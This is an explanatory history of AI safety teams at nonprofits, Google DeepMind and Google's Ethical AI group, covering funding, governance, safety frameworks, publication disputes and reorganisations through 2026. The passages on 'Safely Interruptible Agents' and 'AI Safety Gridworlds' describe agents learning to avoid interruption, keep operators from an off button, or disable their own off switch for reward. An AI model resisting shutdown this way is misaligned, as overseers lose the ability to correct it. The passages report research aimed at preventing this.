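# AI safety teams inside companies: how they moved, changed and dissolved, from the first research labs to 2026

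## Safety research before the companies, and what a safety team does

An AI safety team is a group inside an AI developer that works to find, measure or reduce harm from the developer's models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all employ people to do this, and much of the research on AI safety now comes from companies that sell the systems being studied. As recently as 2014, nearly everyone who worked full-time on the dangers of very capable AI worked for one of two small organisations funded by donations and grants.

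### The early nonprofits

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the site of the forecasting project AI Impacts, roughly totals the budgets of organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk (human extinction, or a loss about as permanent) from machine superintelligence. The total for 2014 was $1.75 million, almost all of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and again to $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme of this kind. The count leaves out near-term policy work and mainstream computer science on topics like software verification, so it is a better measure of the community focused on existential risk than of AI safety research as a whole.

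MIRI's researchers worked on mathematical problems, such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved, and how to design a system that lets its operators correct it. Malo Bourgon (2016) reported in *2015 in review* that the research staff had grown from three people to six during 2015, and that MIRI had received $1,584,109 in contributions. Its funding was uneven. A single anonymous gift of $219,000 made up about 14% of the total, the investor Peter Thiel had stopped giving, and an earlier large donation from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb had been a one-off. Later Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that came to fund much of the field, commissioned reviews of five of MIRI's best results and then gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research.

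FHI worked on a wider range of subjects and, for a while, had more money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and at first it had three other salaried researchers. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its researchers, 60% of its funding up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School (an interdisciplinary body within the University of Oxford), 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. It hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its funding grew after Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff peaked at around 40, though many of them worked on pandemics, ethics or government policy.

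From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, an insider, says bureaucracy slowly stifled it. The faculty would presumably give a different account.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, came last and had the most conventional academic standing. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led it. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year if donors funded it fully. Open Philanthropy was less sure, and estimated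 a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. It later renewed the grant with $11,955,246 over five years.

### Why the work moved

The company teams started small. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, Google DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents (most of them recent arrivals), and OpenAI and Google Brain, then a separate Google lab, had between 0.5 and 1.5 each. These figures are guesses based on conversations with researchers. Several key people had already left MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute, a grant-giving nonprofit, for DeepMind and OpenAI. AI Impacts assumed that an industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and compute. At that rate, a researcher who moved from a thinly funded nonprofit to OpenAI became roughly ten times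 as expensive, regardless of any change in the quality of the work, so the early spending figures probably overstate how fast the field grew.

Safety researchers were drawn to companies mainly by access to the models. MIRI's agenda put little weight on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, and a mathematician could pursue it with a whiteboard. Once neural networks became the systems people worried about, researchers needed models to experiment on. For example, to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, a researcher has to train a model, change something and train it again. An outsider who can only send prompts to a finished product cannot do that. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024), a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists stronger models,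 more compute, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators as possible advantages of working inside a company.

Compute alone became a serious cost for universities. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $2,587,634 over three years so that Jacob Steinhardt's lab could buy computing for safety research. That is nearly half the size of its five-year grant to launch Russell's centre.

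Evidence on pay is weaker. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from the grantmaker to the company, and a commenter said Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. That figure comes from one person, who had to retract the comparison with Open Philanthropy's salaries. But nobody in the discussion disputed that companies pay more, and equity makes up a large part of the package.

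Another reason to join a company was the hope of influencing its releases. People can write better rules for launching a model when they have access to those who launch it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar documents. These are generally called safety frameworks, and they are a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. The 80,000 Hours guide favours joining, but it advises readers not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture or decisions.

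### The case against joining

Critics answer that a safety researcher employed by an AI developer helps the developer. 80,000 Hours concedes that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up progress towards systems that could be very dangerous. Safety jobs are at best a partial exception. RLHF helps to control models, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is a better product. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which research does.

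A safety team can also give a company credibility, which is harder to measure than speed. A company with well-known safety researchers can point to them when it talks to legislators, recruits and investors, whether or not those researchers have ever stopped the company from doing something.

The forum essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is the most critical. It argues that one more researcher will not much improve the odds, because the leading developers put most of their resources into capability and none has a workable plan for aligning systems smarter than people. A researcher who does find something important may also be contractually barred from sharing it outside the company. The finding might then protect only that company's models, which matters a lot if the danger could come from any of several companies.

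80,000 Hours describes how "golden handcuffs", or pay that rewards staying, lead people to leave a company later than they think they should. It also warns that social pressure from colleagues can shift a newcomer's views, and that a government or an independent evaluator may later distrust an applicant who still holds company shares.

Turning down a job offer does change something, according to the guide, because a company makes an offer when it expects this candidate to do better work than the next one. The guide therefore gives little weight to the common defence that somebody else would take the job anyway. The same reasoning supports accepting the offer if the work is good, since an able person adds to it.

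Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, even though he accepts most of the critics' premises. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The two sides can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about how much an insider changes what the company does. Nobody has measured that effect, and it very likely differs from one kind of safety job to another.

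### Four jobs under one name

Alignment research is work on making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Product safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans around a model that is already in customers' hands. Policy or ethics staff write the rules of use, study effects on society and deal with governments. (The 80,000 Hours list of risk-reducing roles is cut differently. It has no separate entry for product safeguards and includes information security, e.g. stopping thieves from copying a model.)

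The table gives the usual pattern. Companies vary, and they redraw these charts often.

| Job | Where it can sit | Hold over a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | Research division, under a chief scientist or head of research | Weak. The team can warn, or supply a fix |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Research, security, or a separate group that reports to senior management; outside contractors do some of it | Strongest on paper, since a result above a threshold can trigger duties under the safety framework |
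| Product safeguards | Product or engineering, often under the name "trust and safety" | Practical. A launch may need the team's sign-off, under a deadline that product managers set |
| Policy or ethics | Legal, public affairs, or an office near the chief executive | Mostly advisory |

In all of these positions, the team normally makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a committee of senior managers decides. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but it meets only occasionally and gets most of its information from management. Whoever elects the board has authority over it. A mediocre evaluation team whose reports go straight to the directors has more power over a launch than a team with an excellent test whose reports go no further than the head of product.

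### What each legal form lets a board do

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose, so they may give up revenue or cancel a product if the purpose calls for it. In the United States, a state attorney general can step in if they misuse the nonprofit's assets. But a nonprofit cannot sell shares to raise money, and training large models costs more than donors have usually been willing to give.

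A capped-profit company tries to get round this. Investors can earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that cap goes to a nonprofit. The law has no separate category for such companies, so the cap is set in their agreements with investors. OpenAI adopted this form in 2019 and placed the company under its nonprofit's board. Such a board can, at least formally, put the mission ahead of investors, but in practice it also has to consider that investors and employees can threaten to leave.

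A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This protects a board that wants to delay a profitable release, but does much less to force a reluctant board to delay one. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance the two, and the public that the purpose is meant to serve cannot. Who elects the directors therefore matters more than the company's legal status, and Anthropic has added a trust with the power to choose some of them.

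A wholly owned subsidiary may have its own board, and even its own ethics charter, but the parent company appoints the directors and can replace them. The board can therefore stop a release only as long as the parent allows it. DeepMind has been in this position since Google bought it in 2014.

### Independence, incentives and continuity

An outsider cannot tell from legal form and job titles how a safety group fares when it is inconvenient. Three questions help, and each has a visible sign to look for.

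A safety group is independent to the extent that it can reach, report and act on findings without the consent of people who benefit from a release. A launch that the company delayed or changed because the group objected is stronger evidence of independence than a written right to object, which may never be used.

Incentives are the pay, equity, status and deadlines that make it easier or harder to raise a safety concern or act on one. One can assess them by checking whether employees who leave and criticise the company keep their vested equity, meaning the shares or similar units they have already earned. Managers' incentives need the same scrutiny as researchers'. Carlsmith points out that leaders hold both the most equity and the most influence, so they lose the most money when they make an expensive decision in favour of safety.

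A safety team has continuity if it keeps its people, compute, projects and commitments after a reorganisation or a departure. One test is how many of its members are still working on the same problem a year later, and with what resources.

The early nonprofits would not have scored perfectly either. MIRI had no product to protect, but it depended on a few large donors who could stop giving. FHI had money it could not spend because a faculty with no stake in any AI release controlled its hiring. FHI's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should handle AI, survived best. It left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and continued as an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

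## DeepMind's safety researchers inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do intellectual tasks as well as a person or better. That August, Hassabis presented their approach at the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran under its earlier name. According to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), he had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the event. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. For a while, Thiel was funding both MIRI's mathematical research and DeepMind's work on neural networks.

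DeepMind's founders cared about safety from the start. Rohin Shah, who now leads the company's main technical safety team, cites this in reply to people who suspect that AI companies fund such teams for show. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) writes that a founder who talked about AGI safety in 2010 damaged his prospects. This is a fair point about the founders, but it doesn't establish Google's motives.

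### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) cited two people familiar with the deal who said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Popular Science, in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, described the board as a reported condition of the sale but said it had no idea what that meant.

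Outsiders learned little more over the next three years. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on the board and whether it had met. The only on-record answer came at a press conference in January 2016, when Hassabis said the board had convened, it was "progressing very well" and its discussions were confidential.

Hodson's 2019 account is much more detailed. He reports that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. The agreement gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. One person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology. Another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions and said only that ethics oversight had been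 a priority from its earliest days. Hodson's is the best account of the agreement, but it relies on anonymous sources, and neither company has published the text.

Even if Hodson's sources are right, the agreement was narrow. It applied to AGI, and people who work on AGI disagree about how to recognise it. As described, it gave the board no say over ordinary products that DeepMind helped Google build, however risky they were.

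DeepMind's health division had a separate panel of outsiders, and its history is better documented. Suleyman set up the division in 2016 to build an app that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the work needed patients' records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, thought its governance was more radical than Bracken had expected, since members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

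But when Google wanted the division, they could do no more than speak openly. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google's new health business would absorb its health division, and gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

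### The autonomy talks

The founders wanted more than a review board. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more independence and had failed. According to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

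Such a structure would have changed who chooses the directors. British nonprofits are commonly companies limited by guarantee, which have members but no shares. If DeepMind had become something like this, Google could have remained its funder and customer but would have lost a parent company's power to replace the board. The directors could then have refused to hand over a model, though Google could still have cut off DeepMind's money and computers.

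Google objected on financial grounds, telling DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense after so much investment, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, only £54 million. In 2019 it lost £477 million.

DeepMind had some informal bargaining power, which Hodson attributes to its researchers' loyalty to Hassabis, its flattering publicity, and the sympathy of Larry Page, the Google co-founder who then ran Alphabet. But Hassabis's stock from the sale was probably worth around £100 million, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payout. This would have made it costly to threaten to quit, although Hodson doubts that money matters much to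 Hassabis.

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. He said an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Olson identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

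It is odd that founders with a binding right to control AGI spent years asking for a new legal structure. They may have wanted a say over systems well short of AGI, or trusted the 2014 contract less than Hodson's source did. It is unclear from Olson's report what happened to the original board.

### What the safety researchers did

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, and the team continued its research throughout the talks. One of its first papers was *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes, and an operator sometimes presses a button to stop it before it rolls out into the rain. Each stop reduces the robot's reward, so it may learn to avoid the door or to keep the operator away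 from the button.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if the interruptions would never happen again. They showed that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already learns this way. It updates its estimate of how good an action is as if the best available action will come next, even when the operator forces the robot to do something else. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the robot took next, so it needs a small correction to keep forced actions from distorting what it learns.

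*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, turned eight such problems into small test environments resembling simple board games. The agent sees a reward, but the researchers also track a performance score hidden from it, and in several of the games the two differ. In one, the agent can collect more reward by pressing a button that disables its own off switch. Two of the best learning algorithms of the time earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score. The environments were useful mostly because they let people run tests on these problems instead of only arguing about them.

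In 2018 Leike and colleagues set out a longer research programme on reward modelling, building on joint work by DeepMind and OpenAI on learning from human feedback. In reward modelling, researchers train a model to predict what a user would approve of, then use its predictions as the reward when training an agent. For tasks that a person cannot judge alone, Leike and colleagues proposed using agents they had already trained to help.

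Leike left for OpenAI in 2021. Geoffrey Irving had already moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he ran the Scalable Alignment team before joining the British government's AI Security Institute. More recently, Josh Engels left for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models.

The agenda continued after these departures. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still lists a research area on how weak overseers can give good incentives to strong AI systems. The team now puts most of its effort in that area into debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, the team had focused on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The tool mostly failed on practical tasks, and the team moved most of its effort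 elsewhere. The team believes this decision influenced interpretability research well beyond Google.

### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI lab, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. In a published memo to staff, Google DeepMind promised faster progress and more capable systems, developed "safely and responsibly". *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind.

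The merger gave Hassabis a much larger lab, but also made him responsible for Gemini, the model behind Google's AI products. DeepMind's safety researchers now worked in the unit that had to ship Gemini, which brought them closer to both the important decisions and the deadlines.

By August 2024 they belonged to an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), the team's own overview, describes three groups within it. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah helps to lead, works on severe future risks. Gemini Safety trains the current models to behave safely, and a smaller group studies how to align models with people who hold different values. Legg, the co-founder, was the AGI team's executive sponsor, and its leaders also included Allan Dafoe, who had led the governance group that left FHI.

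The AGI team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. A team member put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on how the team is defined, not counting those who work on present-day safety. It had three or four people in 2016. The team hasn't published a newer figure, including in its July 2026 summary.

Shah wrote in 2025 that none of the team's projects was short of compute, and that he did not expect this to change. He was "pretty unsure" whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had on this one team. Shah was a manager trying to recruit people, but his claims are specific, and former colleagues could have contradicted them in public.

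### The framework, and who decides on a release

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Staff test for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. If it gets close enough, the company has to work out a response.

The AGI team led this work for all of Google, and Shah cites it as evidence that the company takes the subject seriously. Hassabis and Legg could not approve such a document on their own, as they might have at a startup, so the team had to persuade people across the company. Shah argues that those people would have ignored it if nobody cared. But a document that needs approval from so many people is likely to lose its strongest promises. Critics pointed out that the first version contained no commitments, and the team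 agreed in its 2024 overview. The team argued that the science was too young for commitments and that what mattered was whether people did the work, citing the tests it had run on Gemini 1.5.

Later versions of the framework are stronger. The second, from February 2025, gave more detail on the safeguards Google would expect at each level. It also covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Shah and Farquhar say no other company's framework had a section on this at the time. Version 3 added harmful manipulation to the risks covered, and version 3.1 added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for less severe risks, with lighter requirements.

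None of the versions gives the safety team a veto. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the second version sends the response plan to a "corporate governance body" for approval, and offers three examples:

- the AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads
- the Responsibility and Safety Council, whose chairs in 2025 were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the head of responsibility
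- Google's own Trust and Compliance Council.

These are all internal bodies, and Google has announced no case in which one of them refused a launch. The head of Google DeepMind ranks above them, followed by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and then Alphabet's board. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes that elect the board. Brin told an audience in June 2026 that he was deeply involved with Gemini and liked to "poke and prod" the executive in charge of it, according to *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (Love, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2026).

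Shah and Farquhar report that the team helped add probes to Gemini. These are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The team has also worked with Google's security staff to monitor AI agents the company uses internally. Until recently, the researchers avoided Gemini's day-to-day problems because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now think that current models resemble the ones that will matter, and they work closely with the Gemini teams.

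Their summary mentions no launch that Google delayed or stopped because they objected. In a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Shah told Robert Wiblin that getting safety work done among a frontier company's competing constraints was harder than deciding what work to do.

### Publication rules and late safety reports

Hodson reported in 2019 that DeepMind's researchers were complaining about layers of internal approval for their papers. In April 2025, current and former staff told the Financial Times that the company had tightened the rules further. It could impose a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that made Gemini look bad beside OpenAI's model. Google DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability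 to publish and contribute to wider research.

For most AI research this is ordinary commercial secrecy. It matters more for safety, where a finding about one company's model may apply to the others. The AGI team still publishes a lot, including results that reflect poorly on approaches it had bet on. But Shah and Farquhar say that most of their work on safeguards is unpublished, as are the recent debate experiments. Outsiders cannot tell how much is unpublished because of the rules and how much because researchers are too busy to write it up.

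At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised governments that they would be open about how they assess severe risks. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. A short card followed about three weeks after the launch, and critics found little in it about dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

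Google's distinction between an experimental release and a general one is weak, because people could already use the model. A tester's private findings do not replace a public report. The episode shows that Google could launch the model before the public had the documents, but not that the model was dangerous or that the safety team had skipped its tests.

### The 2026 reorganisation

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, would run the unit and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that his main focus was the Gemini roadmap. The flagship Gemini model was months late, and researchers were leaving for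 startups, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The formal change may matter less than it seems, since Love and colleagues report that oversight of Gemini had already shifted to Kavukcuoglu over time. But DeepMind had no legal structure of its own, so whatever independence it kept had depended on Hassabis's standing. Page, whom Hodson portrays as a sympathetic boss, had stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in 2019.

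Later that month, news outlets reported that Google was transferring its AI Responsibility team, about 90 people under Helen King, from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Gemini for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, which relayed a Quartz report in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). The transfer was due to finish in early September. Shah's AGI team is separate, and the reports do not list it among those moving.

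Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together and give them more influence over models and products, but some of the people affected worried about losing independence and contact with DeepMind's developers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a concern that the team would be less able to spot risks in new models.

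There is a reasonable case for the move, because an evaluation team outside the lab no longer answers to the executive whose launch it might delay. But Global Affairs is a strange place to put the team, because that division has to defend Google's models to legislators and regulators and so has its own reasons to want reassuring results. Reporting to Alphabet's directors would have made the team independent of the lab without this conflict.

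DeepMind's safety researchers have kept an agenda, a budget and several of the same leaders for longer than most groups in this field, without the legal independence that the founders wanted. This suggests that a safety team can last a long time on its parent company's goodwill. It is weaker evidence that the team could win a serious argument with the company, since no such argument has become public. King has promised that her team will keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and that Google will keep supporting outside publication. By September 2027, it should be possible to check at least the promise about publication.

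## Responsible AI teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

DeepMind's safety researchers mostly studied risks from systems that did not exist yet. Large technology companies also set up responsible AI teams, which work on present harms such as bias, loss of privacy and misuse. These teams criticise products that are already on sale or close to it, so they come into conflict with product managers much sooner than safety researchers do.

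### Google's Ethical AI team

Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, formed the Ethical AI team inside Google Brain in late 2017. Timnit Gebru joined her as co-lead in September 2018. Gebru was known for a study of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photo. The services were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women.

The team had about a dozen members and few formal powers, according to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. It mostly got results by talking to people. When the team noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" for an engineer, one member raised it quietly with a Gmail engineer, and Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the feature. Mitchell sometimes wrote code for product teams herself, because Google did not regularly assign engineers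 to this kind of work.

At least once, the team helped persuade Google to give up potential revenue. Google offered face recognition only for identifying public figures, and only to media companies it had vetted, while Microsoft and Amazon were selling much less restricted services.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Two other responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. That month Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, started work on a paper about the technology's risks. Mitchell and other members of Ethical AI joined them. They called the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" because they saw such models as statistical mimics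 that do not understand what their words imply.

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft that Bender supplied. It covered four risks:

- Training takes a lot of electricity and money. Rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.
- Developers collect so much text that nobody can check it properly. Models may pick up racist and sexist language from it, and they reflect people who write little online poorly.
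- Work on ever larger models takes effort away from systems that might understand language, or that need less data.
- Fluent text fools people, which makes misinformation easier to produce.

The paper had 128 references and no new experiments. An academic who read the submitted version told Simonite it was "middle of the road". But the subject was commercially sensitive because Google was already using a language model called BERT in its search engine.

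Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave staff his version of the internal review in an email that the newsletter Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but the authors had given one day's notice and submitted it to a conference without waiting for feedback. He said reviewers from several departments then decided the paper was not good enough, in particular because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased.

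Gebru told colleagues that she had warned the public relations and policy staff before writing the paper and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Dean had heard about it in October and replied that he would learn from reading it.

The paper may well have been submitted late for formal review even though half the department already knew about it. Dean's complaint that it left out relevant research is harder to accept as a reason for withdrawing it, because authors normally fix such gaps by adding citations. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the paper.

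### Two accounts of Gebru's exit

In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, an executive above Gebru's manager, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave the manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections that he could read aloud to Gebru but not send to her. One was that the paper was too negative about the technology. Gebru wrote a six-page response asking how she might revise the paper.

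On 1 December she offered Kacholia to remove her own name from the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to settle her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference.

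Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately. She added that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

Google has always said that Gebru resigned, and Gebru says Google fired her. They agree on most of the events. Gebru had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date, and Google rejected the conditions and chose the date itself. "Fired" seems closer to what happened, though Gebru did offer to resign.

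The motive is much less clear. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. A Google employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf fight with responsible AI teams that had better relations with product managers. Google explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, but the case showed that managers could block a safety-related finding without telling its authors who objected.

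### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters reported that Google had tightened its control over research papers that year (Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, 2020). Google's standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Under a new procedure, which three employees said began in June 2020, researchers also had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain subjects. These included face analysis, categorisation by race or gender, and bias in Google's own services.

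In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One was a paper on systems that recommend content, like those on YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The authors had raised concerns in a draft about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and removed all references to Google products.

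Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter book. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers removed a discussion of the legal risks but published the finding.

Google declined to comment, and Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the procedure. Dean said Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That figure makes a general ban on the subject implausible, but it does not show what reviewers removed from the papers. DeepMind, a separate lab at the time, later faced complaints about its own publication rules.

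### Mitchell's dismissal and the new management

Mitchell believed discrimination had played a part in Gebru's exit. She wrote a script to search her company email for notes she had kept on incidents that might prove it. Google locked her out of its network in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, quotes the company's finding that she had removed "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, had already said it was worried about retaliation.

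Mitchell may have broken Google's rules on data and also been a critic the company was glad to lose. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google would have fired a less outspoken manager for the same conduct.

The day before the dismissal, Google announced that it would put Ethical AI and several other fairness teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2021) described this as an attempt to calm things down after months of chaos. Kacholia lost her authority over the researchers. Croak had told Gebru that the disputed paper sounded interesting and had asked for a copy, so she was not hostile to the team. But she reported to Dean, and he and Kacholia had made the decision against the paper.

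Dean said he was sorry that Google had not handled Gebru's exit more sensitively. He also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's priorities, which a Google source said meant that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The reorganisation had also cut Bengio's responsibilities, and he resigned in April, as Fortune (2021) reported. He went to Apple. In under five months the team had lost both its leaders and the manager they considered an ally, although Google said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more.

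Gebru decided to work outside the industry, and in mid-2021 she was raising money for an independent institute that would give researchers an alternative to being paid by the Defense Department or Google. She founded it that December as a nonprofit, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Researchers were generally moving into companies, which, as Simonite notes, still offered better pay and more data and computing power.

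### How ethics staff get anything done

The Ethical AI team's dependence on quiet conversations seems to be normal. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Most of the interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics.

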